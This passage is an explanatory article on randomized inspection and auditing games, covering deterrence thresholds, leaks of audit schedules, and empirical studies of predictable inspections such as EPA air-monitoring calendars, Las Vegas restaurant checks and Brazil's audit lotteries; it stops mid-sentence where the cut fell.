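# Randomized auditing when the inspected party may predict the inspector's randomness

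## Why does deterrence depend on the inspectee not knowing where audits will fall?

An inspection game is a game-theory model of an inspector, which checks compliance with a set of rules, and an inspectee, which has agreed to follow those rules but would profit by breaking them. The inspector lacks the people, money or time to check everything. Tax authorities, company auditors, environmental agencies and customs services all face this shortage, as do the bodies that verify arms-control treaties, for which mathematicians developed much of the theory in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models that grew out of that work.

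An inspector that cannot catch most violations relies on deterrence, which means making violations not worth the risk. Deterrence depends on the audit rate, the probability p that a given act, site or period is checked. Even a low rate can be enough, as long as the inspectee does not know which acts will be checked.

### The basic game and its threshold

In the simplest version, each side makes one choice without seeing the other's. The inspectee complies or violates, and the inspector audits or does not. The inspectee gains g from an undetected violation, loses L from a detected one, and neither gains nor loses by complying. The table uses g = 10 and L = 90, with illustrative figures for the inspector.

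| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | inspectee −90, inspector −6 | inspectee +10, inspector −25 |
| Inspectee complies | inspectee 0, inspector −1 | inspectee 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never audits, the inspectee violates, so the inspector prefers to audit. The inspectee then prefers to comply, and the inspector would rather save the cost of the audit. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, treat this cycle as the defining feature of an inspection game. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player sets the probability of each action and leaves the choice to chance.

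Suppose the inspector audits with probability p. An inspectee that violates gains g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it receives (1 − p)g − pL. Complying brings zero. Violating stops paying at the point where the two are equal:

p* = g / (g + L)

The deterrence threshold is the lowest audit probability, as the inspectee sees it, at which a violation has no expected gain. If an undetected violation gains the inspectee g = 10 and a detected one loses it L = 90, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90) = 0.10. At an audit rate of 0.05, a violation is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 on average, so the inspectee violates. At 0.15, it is worth 8.5 − 13.5 = −5, so the inspectee complies.

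Heavier penalties lower the threshold. If L rises to 990, an audit rate of 0.01 is enough. Less reliable audits raise it. Kolokoltsov and colleagues consider audits that catch a violation only with probability λ, which makes the threshold g / (λ(g + L)). If audits miss half of all violations, the required rate doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and if they catch fewer than one in ten, even constant auditing will not deter this inspectee. These results assume that the inspectee is risk-neutral and weighs only average gains against average losses.

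Now suppose the inspector keeps the same rate but audits every tenth day. An inspectee that knows this no longer faces an audit probability of 0.10 each day. The probability is 1 on one day in ten and 0 on the other nine, so the inspectee violates on those nine days, collects 90 and never pays the penalty. An irregular timetable is no better once the inspectee knows it, because the inspectee can still violate safely on every day without an audit.

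Violations that leave lasting traces are an exception. *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, by Sanborn and Lu, reviews research on nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material. One case is a store of spent reactor fuel that inspectors can visit in four months of the year. In 1991 Canty and Avenhaus found that random visits would discover a diversion sooner, on average, than evenly spaced ones, but they assumed that the diverter must pick its date before the year begins. A year later Sanborn dropped that assumption, and the advantage disappeared for a wide class of inspection strategies. Stolen fuel is still missing at the next visit, so a timetable does catch the theft eventually. If the aim is to maximise the chance of discovering the theft within a set time, rather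 than to shorten the average delay, the best plan is still random. Inspectors divide the year into intervals of that length and inspect at the end of each with a fixed probability. An inspectee who knows the timetable can also escape detection if it can finish the violation and clear it away between visits.

### A public rate and a secret draw

The threshold describes how the inspectee responds to a given audit rate. The result depends heavily on how the inspector chooses that rate and whether the inspectee learns it beforehand.

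In simultaneous play, where neither side announces anything, the Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two actions, because a player with a clear preference would stop mixing. With the figures in the table, the inspector audits with probability 0.10 and the inspectee violates with probability 0.05. The inspector then loses 1.25 per period on average whether it audits or not. Some violations therefore still occur in this equilibrium, even though the audit rate is at the threshold.

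The inspector does better by publicly committing in advance to an audit rate of 0.10 or slightly above. The inspectee then gains nothing by violating, so it complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.10, which comes from auditing one time in ten. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The idea goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, who noticed that only the inspector can use it, because an inspectee that has promised to comply can't readily announce how often it intends to violate. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the principle to inspections that can raise false alarms and again conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee acts legally once it knows the procedure.

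The benefit of announcing depends on how the inspector values catching a violation. In the table, the inspector still loses 6 when it catches one, because the regime failed to prevent the violation. If the inspector profited from catching violators, for example by keeping the fines, the benefit of announcing would shrink and could disappear.

Deterrence also depends on commitment. Once the inspectee complies, each audit finds nothing and lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, so the inspector is tempted to skip it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) therefore has the inspector leave the decision to a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probabilities the inspectee can verify. The wheel turns in each period at the same time as the inspectee makes its choice.

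That timing separates the audit rate from the draw, which determines whether an audit happens in a given period. The inspector wants the inspectee to know the rate, since a threat that nobody has heard of deters nobody. But an inspectee that learns the draw before acting violates whenever no audit is coming. It earns (1 − p)g per period, which is 9 in the example, and never pays the penalty L, so raising L even a hundredfold would change nothing. Raising the audit rate to one half would still leave it 5 per period. Only auditing everything would stop it, and the inspector chose random audits because it could not audit everything.

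A predictor is an inspectee who knows more about the coming audit than just the announced rate. A predictor with partial foresight gains more than an inspectee who knows only the rate, but less than one with perfect foresight.

Operators of nuclear plants can already know how often inspectors will visit on average without knowing when. Sanborn and Lu trace the first formal adoption of randomized inspection to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which in 1983 agreed on an approach for plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Inspectors were to make unannounced visits to the centrifuge hall to detect any undeclared production of highly enriched uranium. They were to average 4 to 12 visits a year, depending on the plant and on how long its operator would need to convert it.

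### Spreading a few inspections over many periods

Arms-control negotiators in the cold war faced a harder version of the problem, in which a treaty grants a fixed number of inspections and both sides can keep count of them. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector allowed to examine a set number of items or events. These might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be an illegal explosion. Maschler then generalised the model. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey, also covers the theory's later application to nuclear material accounting and to the agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons.

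In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe Dresher's game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler may make one attempt, in any of n periods. The smuggler knows how many inspections the inspector can make and learns of each one as it happens.

Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in a year of four quarters, and a smuggler gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 if caught. We can solve this by working backwards. If the inspection is still available in the last quarter, the inspector uses it and the smuggler does not smuggle. With two quarters left and the inspection unused, suppose the inspector inspects now with probability p. Smuggling now is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the last quarter is safe only if the inspector has already used the inspection. The two are equal at p = 1/3. Repeating this step for three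 quarters and then four gives the inspector's probabilities for the whole year.

| Quarter | Chance of inspection, if the inspector has not yet used it | Chance as seen from the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2/5 |

The inspector thus spreads its one visit evenly over the first three quarters and gives the last quarter double weight. For m inspections over n periods, von Stengel's general solution puts the probability of inspecting in the first period at

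p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) · b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m.

Here b is the penalty in units of the gain, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With one inspection, the formula reduces to 1/(n + b), which gives the 1/5 in the table. If being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, b is zero and p is m/n, so every set of inspection dates is equally likely.

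In von Stengel's recursive games, each period leads into a smaller game of the same kind. The inspectee can commit several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last is worth most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. If the penalty stays in proportion to the gain, the inspector's best probabilities of inspecting do not depend on how many violations the inspectee has already got away with. This helps because an inspector rarely knows what happened in the periods it did not inspect.

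In the four-quarter example, the smuggler gains 3/5 on average even when the inspector plays optimally. Under inspector leadership, this gain arises because the smuggler acts legally while the inspection is outstanding and smuggles once the inspector has used it, which happens before the last quarter in three years out of five. The smuggler does not need to predict a random draw because it can count the inspections already made. Von Stengel mentions, as a possible extension, a treaty that sets an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If the inspector makes a fresh draw in every period, the inspectee cannot use past inspections to predict the next one.

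An inspector should sometimes inspect early instead of holding inspections back. In a variant that Ferguson and Melolidakis solve, a firm has twenty truckloads of toxic waste and twenty days in which it may dump one load a day, while the inspector can watch on only one day. Legal disposal costs 1/2 per load, and each detected dumping costs 1. The inspector should use its only visit on the first day with probability 1/2. This follows from the threshold formula, because dumping a load saves the firm 1/2 if the inspector isn't watching and costs it an extra 1/2 if the inspector is.

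### Random to whom?

In all these models, "random" describes what the inspectee knows. Suppose the inspector rolls a die under a cup to choose which of six warehouses to visit. Once the die stops, the outcome is settled. A clerk who lifts the cup knows it, but it is still random to the warehouse keepers, who have not looked. Deterrence requires only that the keepers not know the outcome. A schedule that passes every statistical test for randomness does not deter an inspectee who has a copy of it.

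Any measure of unpredictability has to be relative to an observer. The usual one is min-entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the observer's best guess is right, measured in bits. If an inspector picks one of eight days with equal probability, an outsider's best guess is right one time in eight, so the min-entropy is 3 bits. For someone who has seen the chosen day in the inspector's diary, it is 0.

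A low audit rate gives each day's draw little min-entropy. At a rate of 0.10, anyone who guesses "no audit today" is right nine times in ten, so the draw holds only about 0.15 bits. Audits at this rate can still deter, because the threshold already accounts for the nine days without an audit. Deterrence fails when the inspectee has information that lowers its own estimate of the audit probability below 0.10 on some days. It will violate on those days, even if the average over all days is exactly the rate the inspector announced.

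It could gain such knowledge, or make it unnecessary, in four ways:

- Computing. Many schedules come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short secret value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An inspectee that works out the seed from past audits has all the future ones as well.
- Measuring. If the draw comes from a physical process such as a tumbling die or electronic noise, sufficiently fine observation of the device might reveal the result before the inspector acts on it.
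- Reading behaviour. An audit takes preparation. Somebody books a car, clears a diary or asks for a file, and the choice may show in what the inspector does before it arrives.
- Influencing. An inspectee that can tilt the source towards "no audit" on the days it cares about does not have to predict anything.

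## How much prediction does it take to defeat deterrence?

A predictor probably has a hint that beats chance, such as a pattern in past visits or a tip from a driver, and only rarely a copy of the audit schedule. Deterrence can survive a weak hint if the inspector audits more often, but the cost of the extra audits rises quickly as the hint improves.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the inspectee receives an "audit" or "no audit" signal before each period. The signal is "audit" with probability a when an audit is coming and with probability b, the false-alarm rate, when none is coming. The inspectee violates only after a "no audit" signal.

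Its decision depends on how likely an audit still is after that signal. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Before the signal, the odds of an audit are p/(1 − p). The signal reads "no audit" with probability 1 − a when an audit is coming and 1 − b when none is, so seeing it multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Deterrence holds if the result is no lower than the odds at the deterrence threshold p*:

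[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≥ p*/(1 − p*)

The threshold in the earlier example is an audit probability of 0.10, or odds of 1/9. Suppose the signal has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the inspector audits 20% of periods, twice the threshold. The odds of an audit start at 1/4, and a "no audit" signal cuts them to 1/16, a probability of about 5.9%. This is below the threshold, so the inspectee violates. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, it earns 2.8 per period on average. To deter it, the inspector needs starting odds of 4/9, which means auditing about 30.8% of periods.

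The table repeats the calculation for signals that are equally reliable whether or not an audit is coming.

| Reliability of the signal | Audit rate needed | Audits compared with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 10% | 1 × |
| 60% | 14.3% | 1.4 × |
| 80% | 30.8% | 3.1 × |
| 90% | 50% | 5 × |
| 99% | 91.7% | 9.2 × |
| 100% | 100% | 10 × |

Deterrence depends on the audits that the signal misses. A signal that misses half of all audits but never gives a false alarm raises the required audit rate only to 18.2%. A signal that never misses an audit defeats deterrence even if it gives a false alarm on nine out of ten audit-free days, because the inspectee can safely violate on the days without an alarm.

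A heavier penalty can deter an inspectee whose signal is imperfect. At an audit rate of 20%, raising the penalty from 90 to 160 deters an inspectee whose signal is 80% reliable. At 99% reliability, the penalty would have to be 3,960. Against a perfect predictor, 1 − a is zero, which makes the left side of the condition zero at every audit rate below 1, so no penalty is enough and the inspector has to check everything.

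In the running example, auditing every period costs the inspector 1 per period, ten times what it spends when nobody can foresee the audits. If the inspected party could foresee them and the inspector audited only 10% of periods, the inspector would lose 22.6 per period on average, nearly all of it from violations in the other 90%.

The inspector may not notice, because it sees only what its audits find. With the 80% signal and an audit rate of 20%, the inspectee violates in 68% of all periods but in only 20% of those with an audit. Audits never catch an inspectee that predicts them perfectly, so its audit record is the same as that of one that always complies.

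A predictor might also hide its advantage. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, models a spy who always knows the opponent's move and must decide how often to use that knowledge. The opponent estimates the spy's success rate and ends the relationship once the estimate passes a limit. If the limit is one in four, a spy who values the next round at more than about 82% of the present one deliberately fails about three times for every success and carries on forever. A less patient spy takes what it can until the opponent leaves. By the same logic, a patient predictor of audits might accept an occasional penalty to avoid suspicion. Wang's opponent follows a mechanical rule, though, and Wang concedes that a regular pattern of failures followed by a success would probably attract attention.

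### Choosing where to violate

An inspectee with many places to violate needs less information than one deciding whether to violate in a single period. Suppose an inspector checks each warehouse in a large port independently with probability 1/2, and a smuggler needs only one warehouse. Without information, the smuggler gets caught half the time. Now suppose the smuggler learns one bit, whether the inspector will check warehouse 1, and uses warehouse 2 if so and warehouse 1 if not. The inspector then catches the smuggler only by checking both, which happens one time in four. Two bits are enough to identify an unchecked warehouse among four, if there is one, and reduce the chance of capture to 1/16. Three bits are enough to identify one among eight and reduce the chance to 1/256.

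Alon, Emek and colleagues (2010) prove in *Adversarial Leakage in Games* that this squaring holds for every game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the outcome is either success or failure. If the highest probability of success a player can guarantee is q, an opponent who knows the player's probabilities and can choose k bits to learn about the actual draw can cut it to q^(2^k) or less, however the player randomizes.

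If the smuggler's threshold is 0.10, the inspector would need to check 32% of warehouses to withstand one bit of prediction, 56% to withstand two, 75% to withstand three and 99.8% to withstand ten.

An inspector with very high coverage can tolerate a few leaked bits. Alon and colleagues show that a player who succeeds with probability 1 − ε still succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^k·ε after k bits leak. An inspector that catches 99% of violations will therefore catch at least 92% after three bits leak. Protection is mostly lost once 2^k is much larger than 1/ε, so ten leaked bits leave this inspector with almost none.

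In these results, the opponent picks its questions after seeing the inspector's probabilities. If the inspector instead knows in advance which facts will leak, it can plan around them. In some games, it then loses almost nothing until the number of leaked bits reaches a fairly sharp threshold, which grows extremely slowly with the number of schedules the inspector can choose from.

### When one site gives away another

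Leaks are often indirect. If one team always visits two neighbouring plants on the same trip, a manager who sees the team at the first plant can warn the second. This can happen even if each plant is audited at exactly the announced rate, because the visits are correlated.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for guards and attackers. The defender can guard only some of the targets. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded, and may also discover whether one particular target is guarded at that moment.

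In their example, two guards cover four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if a guard is there and loses 2 if not. At target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 or loses 1. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which breaks even on average. The table shows what happens when the attacker can always see whether target 1 has a guard.

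| How the defender places the two guards | Chance of a guard at targets 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Defender's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together (2/3 of the time), or 3 and 4 together (1/3) | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3 |
| All six possible pairs, in unequal proportions | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, plus target 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 |

When the guards move in fixed pairs, an attacker who sees whether target 1 is guarded can work out the whole deployment. Mixing the pairs hides more of the deployment while keeping the same coverage at every target. The best plan always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there. Similarly, an inspector that knows which site leaks information can check that site every time, but this leaves fewer checks for the other sites.

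The defender needs to calculate only one probability per target if nothing can leak, but if leaks are possible, the probability of guarding each pair of targets together matters too. Xu and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If only a few known targets can leak, an efficient exact method exists.

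For other cases, they offer two approximations. One is maximum-entropy sampling, which keeps each target's coverage fixed and otherwise spreads the probability as evenly as possible over the combinations of targets. The other takes a standard method that uses at most one more combination than there are targets, and shuffles the targets before every draw so that it uses many more. Both keep the coverage that would be best without a leak, so neither could find the plan that always guards target 1.

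Xu and colleagues tested the methods on data from checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. The defender did much worse when even one target leaked. The best plan lost about half as much as the standard method in the simulations, and about 65% as much on the airport data. When any target could leak, maximum-entropy sampling and shuffling performed nearly as well as the best plan and took seconds to compute instead of about three minutes.

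### An inspection that nobody notices

Sometimes the inspectee chooses when to start a violation that continues until someone finds it, such as an illegal discharge into a river. Diamond modelled an inspector with one surprise visit during the year and a guaranteed inspection at the end. The inspector wants a short time between violation and discovery, and the inspectee wants a long one. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, restate this model and extend it to inspections that can give wrong results.

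If the operator knows the visit will come at midyear, it can discharge for six months, either before or after the visit. Diamond's solution draws the date at random from the first 63% of the year, with probability density 1/(1 − s) at time s, so later dates in that span are somewhat more likely. The operator can then discharge for at most 1/e of a year on average, about 4.4 months, whatever date it starts.

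This works only if the operator doesn't notice the visit. An operator that does notice can cheat from the first day until the visit, or from the visit until the end of the year. These two periods add up to a year, so one of them must average at least six months, and a random visit is no better than a fixed midyear one. The same reasoning helps explain why the advantage of random visits disappeared in Sanborn's work on spent fuel.

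Rothenstein and Zamir add false alarms, which tell the operator that the inspector has used its visit. If inspections never miss a violation, the operator gets about 4.5 months under their formula when 10% of visits to an innocent plant raise a false alarm, and 5 months when half do. This rises toward six months as the false-alarm rate approaches 100%.

Knowing the date beforehand helps the operator far more. Under Diamond's random schedule, an operator with perfect foresight would average about 8.1 months undetected, because it could always pick the longer side of the visit. Against such an operator, the inspector would do better to announce a midyear visit. Choosing only between these two schedules, the inspector should prefer the fixed date if the chance of a complete leak exceeds about 43%.

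### When leaks help the inspector

Whether a leak hurts the inspector depends on what leaks and on how much the inspector was already auditing.

A leak of the audit rate can help the inspector. *Games with Espionage*, by Solan and Yariv, models players who can buy imperfect information about their opponents' decisions. Wang points out that this kind of spying gives the spy knowledge, but a target that knows about the spying can commit to a strategy and gain the advantage of moving first. An inspector gets the same advantage by announcing its rate. Wang also describes a model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano in which an established firm benefits from a rival's spying if both know how accurate it is. If only the rival knows, greater accuracy benefits the rival. Uncertainty about spying also has drawbacks, as *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) finds that a wartime target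 that suspects a spy is inclined to hedge its communications.

A leak of the draw can help an inspector that audits too rarely to deter anyone. At an audit rate of 5%, half the threshold, an inspectee without a signal violates in every period. With the 80% signal, it receives an "audit" warning in 23% of periods. Each warning raises its estimate of the audit probability to about 17%, so it complies in those periods. The inspector could do better by publishing a list of half the days and promising not to audit on them. Its audit rate on the remaining days would then be 10%, enough to deter violations on those days. With the earlier payoffs, the inspector loses about 24 per period with no signal, 19 with the signal and 12.6 with the published list.

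Leaks can also run from the inspectee to the inspector. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) describes two firms that must each discuss decisions with a board, so each believes that its plans have a small chance of reaching the other. Neither firm stops cooperating, because a leaked plan to do so would bring harsh punishment. *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui, 1988) had earlier linked espionage and cooperation in a repeated two-player game. If an inspector audits 5% of periods and always acts on a tip, a 5.3% chance of hearing about a planned violation would raise the total chance of an audit to the 10% threshold.

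### Randomizing against Death

Philosophers have studied randomizing against a predictor in a problem called Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that they have an appointment tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city by predicting, very accurately, where the traveller will be. As Arbital's *Death in Damascus* explains, travellers who notice themselves deciding to stay know that staying is fatal and that Aleppo would be safe. If they decide to leave, the reverse is true.

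In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed added a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose the city. Death can predict whether the traveller accepts, but not how the coin lands. Ahmed intended this as a counterexample to causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, judges an act by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had chosen it.

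Lu's *On Dicing with Death* gives the calculation. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. If the traveller thinks Death is in Damascus with probability d, going to Aleppo is worth 10d, staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − d), and tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The better of going and staying is always worth at least 5, so causal decision theory never recommends tossing the coin. Yet travellers who choose a city directly almost always die, while half of those who toss the coin survive.

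The argument works only if Death cannot foresee the coin but can foresee everything else. A causal decision theorist ends up indifferent between the cities, so something other than reasons has to break the tie. A blog post also called *Dicing with death* compares the average results when Death can predict that tie-break, the coin, both or neither.

| What Death can predict | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
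|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection works only if Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. *Dicing with death* argues that even then, causal decision theory does not recommend staying torn, because that means certain death. The theory does not recommend tossing the coin either, because a traveller sure to toss it could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo. It therefore has no stable recommendation, though tossing the coin is the best of the unstable options.

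Lu doubts that the story makes sense. Death could not use past behaviour to predict how the tie will break, because the situation has no precedent, and simulating the traveller's reasoning would only reproduce the even split. This argument is less convincing if Death can examine whatever physical process breaks the tie. Lu also draws a comparison with penalty kicks, where a gadget that randomizes the kick at the last moment helps against a goalkeeper who reads the kicker's body, but not against one who chose a side earlier. Lu thinks Death is like the goalkeeper who chose earlier, so paying the fee doesn't help the traveller.

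Others accept that the case counts against causal decision theory. Soares and Levinstein use it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* to motivate functional decision theory, in which agents treat their choice as determining what their decision procedure does everywhere, including inside a predictor's model of them. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon considers it an open problem how causal decision theory should respond to this kind of instability.

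An inspector can largely avoid the dispute because it chooses its method of randomizing before the inspectee acts, and the inspectee responds to that method. Paying for an unpredictable coin can therefore be rational under both theories. How much to pay depends on how unpredictable the coin is. If Death could predict the toss correctly 80% of the time, the merchant's offer would be worth 2 before the fee instead of 5.

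## What happens when real inspections can be foreseen?

In practice, inspectees rarely have to predict an inspection, because inspectors publish calendars, make appointments, or visit neighbors first, and the news spreads. Economists have used such cases to measure how much people change their behavior when they know an inspection is coming.

### A published calendar for air monitors

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine particles in outdoor air, and every county has to meet the limits. Most monitoring sites collect the particles on filters, which staff take to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites sample only every sixth day. It estimated in 1993 that this costs about $21,000 per site each year, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. At the end of each year, the agency posts the next year's sampling dates on its website.

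Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure particle pollution on the other five days. The data covered the areas around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual gap between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

Hardly anything else in nature or business runs on a six-day cycle, so the calendar is the obvious explanation. Zou found no gap near sites that sample every day, or near more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. The gap near 490 sites that closed during the period was about 2.1% while they operated, and it disappeared afterwards.

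The gap was larger than average when the stakes were high. It was over 7% after a month in which a county's fine-particle level exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero after a spell of clean air. Zou also found that the gap came from lower pollution on monitored days, with little change on other days, so the official readings understated the pollution residents usually breathed.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises areas rather than individual factories, which gives local governments a motive to reduce pollution on monitoring days. Local governments were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy on those days. But this accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings and can hardly explain the whole gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants run at about 60% of capacity and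 could shift work between days, though Zou had no direct record of any factory doing so.

Sites that sampled every third day showed a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Random dates could make sampling harder to predict, but Zou saw two obstacles. Field crews need notice to prepare the filters, and if the EPA drew the whole year's dates in advance, local governments might pass them on to polluters.

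### Kitchens that get a warning

Health inspectors in Las Vegas arrive at restaurants unannounced, but many restaurants share a casino, hotel or shopping mall, and an inspector often checks several in one visit. The first restaurant has no warning, while the others wait 84 minutes on average, which is long enough to hear that an inspector is in the building.

Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, compared inspections of the same restaurant, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When a restaurant was inspected first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits and cited 31% more critical violations, the category most directly linked to foodborne illness. They found 26% more violations that a quick reminder to staff can prevent, such as failing to wash hands, but only about 5% more that nobody can fix in an afternoon, such as bad plumbing or an infestation.

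Inspectors choose the order of their visits and might start with the kitchens they suspect, but the results barely changed when Makofske allowed for each restaurant's previous score. They were only slightly weaker among inspectors who had not carried out the restaurant's last inspection. Tired inspectors missing things later in their shifts did not explain the difference either. Las Vegas occasionally sent several inspectors to a large building to check different kitchens at the same time. Makofske recommends this as a cheap way to inspect more kitchens by surprise.

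An appointment gives much more warning. In late May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by scheduled video call. Most other kitchens still got surprise visits. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, compared 505 establishments that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not.

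An inspector on a video call can miss dirt that would be visible in person, so Makofske first looked at five rules that require a thermometer or test-strip reading in both video and in-person inspections. Inspectors found 53% fewer violations of these rules by video, and the decrease disappeared entirely when they returned in person. Most of the decrease appeared at a kitchen's first video inspection, so staff needed little practice to exploit the advance warning.

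Across all rules, video inspections found 41% fewer violations than the earlier average, partly because some violations don't show on video. The first surprise visits afterwards found 28% more than the earlier average. The kitchens had therefore let standards slip between appointments, as well as tidying up for them. This assumes that, without video inspections, their violations would have followed the same trend as those in kitchens that weren't inspected by video. The two groups' trends matched before the pandemic, but hospitals and nursing homes then had an exceptionally hard two years.

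### Audits drawn by public lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. Officials use the national lottery's machinery, and the results are broadcast on television. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends a week or two examining how the municipality used federal money over the previous three to four years.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, put a municipality's average chance of being selected for audit at 1.3% per lottery. Over a mayor's term, this adds up to between 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais and 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. They found 8% less corruption in municipalities undergoing a repeat audit than in those undergoing their first. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. Mayors seem to have been learning how great the risk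 was, since the government held one to seven lotteries a year and nobody could be sure of the rate.

Both groups faced the same lottery, so the 8% is the effect of having been audited, not of randomness. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, changed the risk of an audit. In May 2009, working with the federal audit agency, they arranged for 120 randomly chosen municipalities to be told that 30 of them would be audited a year later. This raised their annual audit risk from about 5% to 25%. The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

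The higher risk had no measurable effect on health services or on cash payments to poor families. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the health result to weaker penalties and weaker evidence than in procurement. Procurement officials risk prison and have to document every step of a purchase, while clinic staff who skip work risk at most their jobs, and an auditor can rarely prove that they were absent. The cash payments had few irregularities to begin with. The experiment also could not rule out that officials moved their corruption to later years or to money outside the federal audits.

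These mayors knew when the auditors would come, because the agency had exempted all 120 municipalities from its regular lotteries until May 2010. The only secret was which 30 would be audited. Keeping that secret was enough because procurement leaves records that auditors can still read a year later. Smoke from a factory is gone by the next monitoring day, so inspectors have to keep the date of factory monitoring secret.

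In the regular lotteries, a municipality that has just been audited is exempt from the next several draws, so its mayor knows that it won't be selected in them. The exemption has grown from 3 draws to 12. Auditors limit the damage by examining several years of spending at once. When the government holds seven lotteries a year, a 12-draw exemption lasts less than two years, and the next audit can still cover most of the money spent during it. At one lottery a year, the exemption would last far longer than the period auditors examine.

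Puerto Rico audits its municipalities on a schedule that officials know. Zamboni and Litschig cite research by Bobonis and colleagues, who found that audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short run. By the next round of audits, the municipalities audited before the election were as corrupt as those audited after it.

### The cost of pure chance

Random inspections are hard to foresee, but many of them go to sites with few violations. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in India that doubled the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself.

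When the regulator used its own judgement, it visited half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and simulated other policies. In the simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants were polluting.

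An inspector can combine the two methods, using judgement to set each plant's audit rate and chance to set the dates. In a year of 250 working days, a plant averaging ten visits would have a 4% chance of one on any given day, and a plant averaging one visit would have a 0.4% chance. Because the dates are random, neither plant could predict a safe day. The Indian experiment did not test this combination, so it is unknown how much of the threefold advantage would remain.

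### Why a clean record cannot rule out prediction

An inspector that targets its visits usually relies on past results. Makofske warns that if some firms can anticipate inspections, targeting on past results may send the extra visits to the firms that are worst at anticipating them rather than to the worst offenders.

Bayes' rule shows why more audits do not solve the problem. To update the odds between two explanations, one multiplies them by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each:

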